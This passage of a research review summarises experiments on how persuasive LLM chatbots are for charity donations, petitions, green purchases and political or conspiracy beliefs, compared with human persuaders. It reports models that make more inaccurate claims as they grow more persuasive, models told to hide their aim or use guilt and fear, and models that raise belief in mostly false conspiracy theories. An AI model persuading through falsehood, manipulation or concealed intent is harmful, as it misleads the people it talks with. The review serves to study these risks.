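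The first target was a simple program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to, so charm had no effect. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out itself. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the researchers replaced the program with real people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's knowledge and values. An LLM can therefore be better than humans at persuading people but worse at working out what someone thinks. This is more consistent with o3 persuading through information than through insight into the other person, although its rhetoric may also have helped.

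If information explains the AI's advantage, humans with enough of it should be able to catch up, as *Just the facts* suggests. The tie between coached debaters and the slowed-down AI partly confirms this, but that test brought the AI down to the human level, and nobody has tried raising humans to the AI's level. One way would be to give canvassers a library of checked facts to paste into the chat. Hackenburg's team disabled copying and pasting so that no persuader could use AI-written text, and prevented persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. These rules made sense for a controlled comparison, but they probably made the humans slower than a real charity's chat team would be.

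### Strangers, voices and doorsteps

The people in these contests were all strangers to each other, but much real persuasion takes place between people who already know each other, such as when a family doctor answers a patient's message about a vaccine. Hackenburg's team point out that such relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies, and many took part several times. The AI led in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but people who would never sign up for such a conversation could respond differently.

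Another limit is that Hackenburg's team built the first three experiments around political issues in general rather than requests to help others. But the AI also beat professional canvassers in the team's fundraising contest for Save the Children, so its lead isn't confined to politics. No study has yet compared a current LLM with trained human persuaders on vaccination or acceptance of minorities.

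If the amount of information is what counts, we would expect the AI's lead to shrink on the telephone, even without anything a human voice might add. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent thinking, while people in conversation speak at around 150. The AI can put 294 words on a screen in under a second, but it would need about two minutes to say them, and few listeners would let it go on that long.

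There is little direct evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders over the telephone. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by telephone with AI agents about political topics, but the experiment compared male-sounding with female-sounding AI voices, not AI with humans. Overall, neither voice was more persuasive. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* reports on a working paper in which AI callers collected less money from people behind on their loans than human callers did. This account is second-hand, and debt collection is a very different kind of persuasion because the person already owes the money. Still, it shows that a lead in typed chat can't be assumed to carry over to the telephone.

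Meeting in person may add something that text and phone calls can't. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call in-person deep canvassing the gold standard for durably changing attitudes on polarising topics. They tested a social media chatbot on prejudice against transgender people, hoping it could achieve a fraction of the effect at a much lower cost. But Hackenburg's team cite large studies that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations. If seeing the speaker and being listened to well add so little, much of the success of in-person canvassing may come from something else.

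## Donations and petition signatures: effects on real action

Conversations with AI can get people to sign petitions and give money, at least in paid studies where people donate from a small bonus. In the largest experiments, these conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 13 to 20 percentage points. In a fundraising contest, AI increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. But the chatbots that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a campaign that wants action can't choose a chatbot based only on how much it changes opinions.

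### A fundraising contest for Save the Children

After comparing AI with debaters and canvassers on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers on raising donations. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers about the charity, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations about the charity typically lasted five rounds and ten minutes.

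The researchers chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers could argue however they liked, while the AI was instructed to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (about 7p). An earlier version of the paper by Hackenburg's team gave effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points, which would put the AI's lead at 10.8p instead of 14.7p. In that version, the canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero (95% CI 0.0 to 12.8).

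People were 6.0 percentage points more likely to donate after talking with the AI than with a canvasser, and those who donated gave 12.9p more on average. As an invented example, suppose 70 out of every 100 people gave an average of 60p after talking with a canvasser, for a total of £42. With the AI, 76 people would give about 73p each, for a total of about £55. About two thirds of the extra £13 would come from larger gifts by the original 70, and the rest from the six new donors.

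The 12.9p figure for larger gifts is a little less certain because it compares only people who gave, and the AI may have persuaded people to give who would have refused a canvasser. If those people gave small amounts, the AI increased other donors' gifts by more than 12.9p.

Participants also rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of getting people to give, such as stirring their emotions or helping them make a plan. They rated the AI higher on all 14, although its instructions covered only one of the seven approaches. The largest gap was 15 points out of 100, on planning, and the gap on facts about impact was 10 points. The AI may have used several techniques without being told to. But people who enjoy a conversation may also rate it highly on everything, so we can't tell from these ratings what raised the donations.

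### Signatures, small gifts and clicks

The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues covered more causes but had no human persuaders. The 14,779 participants, all UK adults, gave 17,950 responses because some took part more than once. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, the treatment of pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The table shows effects relative to a chat on a neutral topic.

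| Action | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Giving part of one's own bonus | +8p (4.9% of the bonus) | Not measured |
| Clicking to raise money, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

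An increase of 19.7 percentage points means roughly one extra signature for every five people who talked with the AI. The larger effect in the second experiment doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign, because the researchers also changed the instructions and some of the petitions.

In the clicking task, which measured effort, each click earned 3p for the organisation behind the petition, so the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p. The increase in clicks depended partly on the child-poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it.

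The AI's effect on donations was also much smaller here than in the Save the Children contest, at 4.9% of the bonus compared with 21.3%. A likely reason is that the petition chatbots had instructions to get a signature, while the contest's AI was trying to raise money. People may mostly do the specific thing a chatbot asks. The contest also used a single charity and a newer model than the first petition experiment, so the request may not explain the whole difference.

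Hackenburg's team reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing and found that the effects in their own study were similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The earlier experiments covered widely different causes and settings, so this is a much weaker comparison than the fundraising contest.

People in the control group could sign the same petitions but had not had seven minutes of encouragement to do so, so a written appeal might have produced some of the same signatures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter comparison. In its nine experiments, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some people talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that also argued for one side of the question.

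On public policy, people who talked with the model were significantly more willing to sign a petition supporting its side than people who read the cards. The two groups did not differ significantly in their donations to a campaign group from a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180. The signing measure was less demanding than in the UK petition experiments, because participants only had to say they were interested in signing anonymously. They also saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so people who changed their minds during the conversation were shown the petition for the model's side. Some of the difference in willingness to sign may therefore come from the conversation's greater effect on opinions.

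### Why opinions and signatures came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues tested many versions of the chatbot in the UK petition experiments and found no significant correlation between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it increased signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

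People's opinions can still affect whether they sign, and on average the conversations increased both support and signing. The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people. They suggest that a campaign seeking signatures could easily choose the wrong version if it measured only how much each one raised support.

The table shows how the eight strategies in the second experiment affected signing.

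| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | +23.7 |
| Making a plan | Settle when, where and how the person will act | +21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Move in small steps from shared values to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
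| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show what an individual action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Use evidence to argue that the cause matters | +16.2 |

Chatbots that used facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures but were among the best at raising support. In the first experiment, chatbots using facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other persuasive instructions at random. The two groups had about the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points.

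The same pattern holds for how much people said they had learned. Across the versions in the first experiment, this correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the second experiment were almost identical, at 0.85 and −0.16.

Attitudes shifted mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had. For example, someone whose support rises from 2 to 4 out of 7 has changed their opinion a lot but still has little reason to sign. Someone who starts at 6 and stays there might sign because the chatbot suggested doing it now. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

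This analysis was exploratory, but Hackenburg's team checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters were already near the top of the attitude scale. If the pattern holds, a charity should talk to people who already agree with it when it wants signatures, and to people who do not yet agree when it wants to change minds.

The near-zero correlations are weak evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on signing are unrelated, because they rest on so few versions. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. A moderate link could still exist. The results for facts about the issue are more convincing, because in both experiments those facts did well at raising support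 but had no advantage in getting people to sign.

The choice of strategy also seems to matter less for action than whether the chatbot tries to persuade at all. The best strategy raised signing by only 7.5 points more than the worst, and even the worst raised it by 16.2 points over the neutral chat. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reports a similar result for human persuaders. It analysed the 1,017 Save the Children dialogues that Wang and colleagues collected in 2019, and found that the type of strategy was a poor predictor of donations. People tended to give less when persuaders tried to make them feel guilty. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and some may have turned to guilt because their partner was already refusing.

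The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues avoid that problem because they randomly assigned some participants to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear. On public policy, 30.3% of that model's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% for a model with the same goal but no such instructions. The model instructed to manipulate was not significantly better at changing opinions or getting people to say they would sign a petition.

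### Facts about the problem and facts about the gift

The AI in the fundraising contest relied on facts about what a donation achieves, and it easily beat the canvassers. Its success with facts seems to contradict the petition results, but someone may already believe that child poverty is terrible and still keep their £1 because they doubt it will help. Explaining what the money pays for addresses that doubt in a way that another statistic about poverty doesn't.

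This explanation could plausibly reconcile the results, but there is little evidence for it. In the petition experiments, facts about impact clearly increased signing but were not among the three most effective strategies. The contest tested only one AI strategy, so we don't know whether another would have done as well or better. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test a slower, briefer AI fundraiser, although they had tested a slower, briefer AI in their experiments on attitudes. It's therefore unclear whether the amount of information, which probably explains much of the AI's lead on attitudes, also matters for donations.

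Telling people what their donation would achieve doesn't always increase giving. *Intuitive Donating* (Horn and Karlan, 2018) tested one-line requests in a large online experiment with $1 donations, where people were probably deciding on impulse. Facts about impact did not make them more likely to give, while shorter messages, matching grants and descriptions of the charity's mission did. A ten-minute conversation may make better use of the same facts, because people can ask follow-up questions.

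### Moving money to a more effective charity

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could shift donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the most effective charities in the world. Americans divided $1 between the foundation and their favourite charity before and after either a conversation with an LLM that argued for the foundation, a fixed message that an LLM had written for the same purpose, or a control conversation.

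*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a preprint covering 1,949 people, reports that the persuasive conversation increased donations to the foundation by 45.9% and the written message increased them by 28.7%, both compared with the control conversation. The conference abstract by White and colleagues on the same research gives slightly different figures for the sample (1,952) and the conversation's effect (46.6%), and states that the conversation outperformed the message.

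These are relative increases, which make the small sums involved look larger. If the control group gave the foundation a hypothetical 30 cents, the message would raise that to about 39 cents and the conversation to about 44. Whatever the control group gave, the foundation would receive about 13% more after a conversation than after a message. An LLM wrote both, so the difference can't be due to authorship, but it might be due to the extra time spent in conversation.

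The conversation also shifted people's moral attitudes about giving. That makes it less likely that they were only being polite to the chatbot when they made their decision, though they could have answered the attitude questions out of politeness too.

All the money went to charity either way, as with the GiveWell option in the petition experiments. But if the malaria charity does far more good per dollar, moving 14 cents to it could help people more than persuading someone to give an extra 14 cents to an average charity.

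Changing the donation form may have a similar effect without any argument. Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) describes work by Joshua Greene and Lucius Caviola, who is also one of White's co-authors. They let donors split a gift between a favourite charity and one that experts recommended, which raised support for effective giving by 76%. This doesn't mean the form works better than the chatbot, because the two percentages have different starting points. Everyone in White's experiment could already split the dollar, so the chatbot's effect was in addition to any effect of that option.

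### AI-written appeals without a conversation

When AI writes the appeal but can't reply, its advantage over people is small. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts, each for a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

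In the first experiment, with 658 participants, each AI-written post received an average of 14.2% of the bonus and each human-written post 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, the averages were 13.3% and 10.5%. Together, the three AI-written posts raised about 4.3 cents per person in the first experiment, compared with 3.8 cents for the three human-written posts. In the second, the totals were about 4.0 and 3.2 cents.

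The human writers were not professional fundraisers. In the first experiment, they were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 ordinary Americans, who were offered $10 prizes for the ten most successful posts. The AI's lead may have been larger in the second experiment because the human writers were less skilled.

Caffier and colleagues also tested posts written to suit the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. These posts raised more than generic ones in the second experiment (13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1%) but not in the first.

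The six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments show how people divide money between appeals they see side by side. They don't show whether an AI-written appeal would raise more in total, which is what a charity that sends out one appeal at a time needs to know. An AI-written post could get more money than the others by drawing donations away from them, without increasing the total.

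In Niu, Wang and colleagues' *AI helps until you say it does*, participants received fundraising letters written by AI or by people. Both kinds increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the letters disclosed that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a person's draft. Participants in the Save the Children contest did not learn whether they were talking to an AI, so a charity that is open about using a chatbot could raise less than the contest suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, but that evidence is not about donations.

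### Bonus money and easy signatures

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the actions required little sacrifice. Giving away a bonus received a few minutes ago is easier than giving from one's own bank account. In the experiments by Caffier and colleagues, 90% of participants in the first and 77% in the second gave away at least some of their 10-cent bonus, and those in the second gave away 71% of it on average.

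In ordinary fundraising, the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, but nobody in the contest could give more than £1. In an hour of six ten-minute conversations, a canvasser would have added about 40p to donations and earned £140. The contest tested persuasion and provides little evidence of how much money either the AI or the canvassers could raise in practice.

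A little evidence suggests that the AI's effect on donations grows roughly in line with the sum people have to give. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the bonus from 50p to £4. Among people with £2 or £4, the AI increased donations by 12p, about 4% of the average bonus in that group and close to the 4.9% across all bonus sizes. But £4 is a small windfall, and we can't assume the same percentage would apply to a £50 gift from someone's savings.

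Fundraise Up's *AI-personalized upsell copy* reports a commercial test in which real donors about to make a single donation were asked to give monthly instead. AI rewrote the request to fit each charity's mission and programmes, but this did not increase recurring gifts compared with the standard wording. The AI supplied only some text on a payment screen, so a conversation might do better. Still, the small advantage that AI-written posts had with 10-cent bonuses did not appear here, where people were asked to commit their own money every month.

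The objection applies less to signatures. Signing a petition normally takes little effort, and participants in the UK experiments had to go through the usual steps. But the researchers paid them to have the conversation, and most people who come across a petition online have no reason to discuss it with a chatbot for seven minutes.

Demand effects could also inflate the results measured against a neutral chat. They are a smaller problem for the AI's lead over the canvassers, because both groups had just been asked to give to the same charity.

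More demanding actions may be harder to influence. The clicking task took the most effort, and the AI's effect on it was small and depended on one petition, though the chatbot was instructed to get signatures, not clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues say AI's persuasiveness may differ for higher-stakes decisions, such as large or recurring donations, voting and following public health policy.

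## Which features of a chatbot change its effect

Most design choices only modestly change how persuasive a chatbot is. Telling it to use facts increased its effect on opinions by about a quarter, while giving it details about the person added very little. In one experiment, talking characters led people to choose products with less packaging, but a text chatbot did not. What people learn about the chatbot beforehand can matter more. In a UK experiment, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them halved its effect.

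### Instructions, training and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues tested many of these features on 76,977 UK adults in their *Levers* experiments, where 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues. They randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of the eight.

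Instructions to appeal to moral values or to imitate deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instructions. Crabtree's transgender rights chatbot used both techniques, but prejudice may respond differently from opinions on policy. These techniques may leave less room for facts. Models tended to be more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more fact-checkable claims (a correlation of 0.77), but with only eight sets of instructions, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The advantage of facts applies to changing opinions; other approaches did better at getting people to sign petitions.

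Personalisation added little to the chatbots' effect. Hackenburg's team gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. They also trained models using nine further details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the methods added more than one point in any experiment. A debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggested a larger benefit, but the experiment was far smaller, so its estimate is much less precise.

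Personalisation helps only if different people need different arguments. Hackenburg's team take its small benefit as a sign that people respond to arguments in fairly similar ways. Personal details may be more useful for practical advice, such as the suggestions Remshard's climate chatbot gave.

Developers can also make a model more persuasive through further training. Hackenburg's team trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this method with other changes.

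| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training was the same |
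| Training on 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points higher |

The reply-choosing method made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both charities and dishonest campaigns could therefore run a persuasive chatbot cheaply.

More persuasive versions of the chatbot were often less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. The average version made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. The versions designed for maximum persuasion made 22.5, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate.

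Inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with a larger share of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When Hackenburg's team told one model to make up evidence, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

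### Faces, voices and characters

Most persuasion experiments use text on a screen. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested embodied agents, which are chatbots shown as visible, speaking characters. The study randomly assigned 576 US adults to six groups of about 95. Four groups each spoke aloud with a different animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes, and all the chatbots had the same facts about packaging.

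Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories, such as soap and snacks. One product in each pair had less packaging. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes as consumers. The table shows the immediate effects compared with no conversation.

| Conversation partner | Extra sustainable choices out of 4 (95% CI) | Environmental attitudes (1–7 scale) |
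|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | +0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | +0.22, not significant |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | +0.14, not significant |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | +0.06, not significant |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05, not significant |

The characters changed between 10 and 15 of every 100 choices, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The text chatbot had no detectable effect, and a benefit of more than about 0.3 choices is unlikely.

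Only the whale chatbot improved environmental attitudes significantly compared with no conversation. It also improved them significantly more than the unnamed woman and the Watson likeness did, but not significantly more than the Thunberg likeness. The whale described in the first person how a warming Arctic was affecting its home. Such personal testimony appeared in 55% of the excerpts from its conversations and in at most 23% of those from the other partners' conversations. The effect on attitudes may therefore come from the story, and a person whose home was under threat might have had a similar effect.

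None of the designs changed support for climate policy or the share of a study bonus that people said they would donate. Pledged donations ranged from 2.3 percentage points below those of the no-conversation group to 1.4 points above. The conversations were mostly about packaging and consumption, so these results fit the petition experiments, where the chatbot's largest effect was on the action it asked for.

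The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot is the closest test of what a character adds, because both had a neutral identity and similar instructions. But people who talked with the woman saw a face, heard a voice, and spoke instead of typing, and the two versions ran on partly different software. Any of these differences could have caused the gap. Separating them would require further versions, such as a voice call with no picture, or a typed chat beside a picture of a face. If the voice is enough, a campaign could use an ordinary phone line instead of an animated character.

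The choices were also easy to influence, because nobody had to buy anything and the greener products cost no more. Even people who had no conversation made an average of 0.57 more sustainable choices the second time. Talking aloud about packaging may also have made the expected answer more obvious than typing did.

Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) compared talking sea animals with written material in an earlier experiment, *OceanChat*. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from between 683 and 782 of them, depending on the outcome measured. Participants read a short scientific text with a picture, read a story told by an animated whale, jellyfish or seahorse, or heard from one of these animals and then chatted with it for three rounds.

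Compared with the scientific text, the chat raised intentions to cut down on single-use plastic and buy refillable products by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The story without a chat raised them by 0.04, which was not significant. People who chatted also picked more sustainable products in a mock shop, but they did not become more supportive of climate policy. The result on intentions is strong, but the one on products (p = 0.031) would not remain significant after a Holm correction across the experiment's nine main outcomes.

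The researchers also adjusted these figures for how much people liked and empathised with the animal. The chat could have changed those feelings, so the adjustment may hide part of its effect or distort it. People liked the whale more than the jellyfish, but the choice of animal made no significant difference to beliefs, intentions or product choices.

*OceanChat* didn't test a chatbot without a character, so it can't show whether the animal character or the conversation raised intentions. The story alone had little effect in that experiment, and the text chatbot alone had no effect in the later one. A character may help mainly when people can talk with it, but neither experiment tested this directly, and the two measured different outcomes.

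### Personality and storytelling in charity appeals

A chatbot can also have a personality without a face or voice. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in the UK and EU chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot's eight personalities each combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. Participants then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would donate.

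The amounts raised did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot personalities (p = 0.07). The pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but this difference was only borderline significant. People who talked with the pessimistic chatbots were in a worse mood afterwards and found them less trustworthy and less competent.

Personality could still matter, because each version of the chatbot had only about 45 participants, too few to detect small differences reliably. Some of the personalities were also hard to recognise. In a separate check, 89% of people correctly identified the chatbot's attitude but only 59% identified its level of authority, and only about a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive version as submissive. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version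 raised donations.

People who trusted the chatbot more said they would give more. However, they rated their trust after deciding how much to give, so some may have rated it highly because they had just agreed to give. The pessimistic chatbots raised at least as much as the optimistic ones, though people trusted them less, which suggests that a charity shouldn't choose between designs on trust ratings alone.

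Storytelling made a much larger difference in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, a paper by Thomas Talhelm and co-authors. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes its three experiments, in which participants read an appeal and did not chat with anyone. In the first, 345 people read about a seriously ill girl and could give her any part of 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money. The story was in the first or third person, and participants learned that it came from either an AI or a human fundraiser.

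With an AI fundraiser, people gave 69.8 tokens after the first-person story and 44.8 after the third-person one. With a human fundraiser, they gave 50.2 after the first-person story and 74.7 after the third-person one. The best AI appeal did about as well as the best human one, since the five-token gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Talhelm had expected first-person stories to seem strange coming from an AI. He suggests that a personal story stirs sympathy, but that people are suspicious when a human uses one to ask for money. Participants did rate the human fundraisers as more manipulative. The pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group, which fits the idea that sympathy for a particular person causes it.

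A difference of 25 tokens is very large for a change of narrator, so other researchers need to repeat the result before charities rely on it. The result may also not carry over to a conversation, where a donor could ask the AI whether the story had really happened to it. The whale in the avatar experiment also spoke in the first person, but that experiment had no third-person version for comparison.

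### Disclosing AI and the intent to persuade

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Labelling a chatbot as an AI probably has little effect on how persuasive it is. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with the same chatbot. Their opinions moved 12.6 points towards its position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

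The AI label gave people little new information, because at least 98% in every group realised they had talked to an AI. Knowing this does not seem to affect persuasion much either, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that an AI was about equally persuasive when people believed they were talking to a human.

The evidence on how disclosing AI use affects donations is mixed. Niu and colleagues found that fundraising letters stopped increasing donations once they disclosed the use of AI. In Talhelm's experiments, AI messages designed to pass as human did worse than AI messages that disclosed their source. The appeals and the wording of the disclosures differed between the studies, so a charity would have to test its own appeals and disclosures.

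Disclosing the intent to persuade had a much larger effect. A third group in the UK experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they did not cut the conversation short. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and more strongly favoured penalties against it.

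Part of that reaction may come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. A charity's chatbot that openly states its purpose may lose less than half of its effect, since the chatbot in *Just the facts* was still effective when people knew its aim. The UK experiment can't show how much the concealment mattered, because it disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together.

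Suspicion of political bias also weakens a chatbot's effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued for the view held by most economists. Without a warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

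Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. Their agreement fell by 0.93 points, an effect 23% smaller than without a warning. Others also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, an effect 28% smaller. A more general warning, about biases that AI companies try to correct, reduced the effect less than either of these.

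People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. A climate chatbot could also lose some of its persuasive effect if one party comes to see it as the other side's tool, although most of the effect survived even the stronger warning.

### Persuading people of true and false claims

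The same methods can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an LLM instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

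| Model | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking it, and its normal safeguards made no significant difference. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against a conspiracy theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

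Participants were poor judges of which chatbot to trust. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for them. A health agency therefore can't treat good user ratings as evidence that its chatbot is accurate.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two thirds. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the model did not argue for the conspiracy as told, and it often argued against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the rest.

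The chatbot's effect against the conspiracies was 11.0 points with the instruction, not significantly smaller than the 12.9 points without it. This is encouraging for people who want to use chatbots for good causes. The facts support vaccination, so a vaccination chatbot could probably follow the same rule and lose little persuasiveness. The rule would be especially useful alongside instructions to use many facts, since those lowered accuracy in the *Levers* experiments. But Costello and colleagues tested the rule only on conspiracy theories.

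Someone needs to check what a chatbot leaves out, as well as each claim it makes. A charity's chatbot could describe only its most successful projects, with every figure correct, and leave donors with a false impression of what their money usually achieves.

Corrections can undo some of the effect of a chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, people whom the AI had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory more strongly then had a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, they received the correction immediately, as part of the same study, and someone misled by a chatbot elsewhere may never see one.

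False arguments also had less influence than debunking on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the conspiracy theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the debunking conversations, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations that promoted the theory raised the share who would post in favour by at most 8.8 points, which was not significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe, although no participant actually posted anything.

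## How long the effects last

Most of a chatbot's effect on attitudes and intentions fades within weeks or months. In the longest follow-up so far, AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9. Some effects have lasted better, but in several of those cases the sample had shrunk a good deal by the second survey.

Two experiments in the table below are only partly about prosocial topics. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for letting people buy and sell kidneys, which supporters say would save thousands of lives a year. Walter used a chatbot to move Americans towards the middle on aid to Ukraine, before a second experiment that compared AI with human persuaders on immigration. The table also includes the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues for contrast.

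| Topic and study | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
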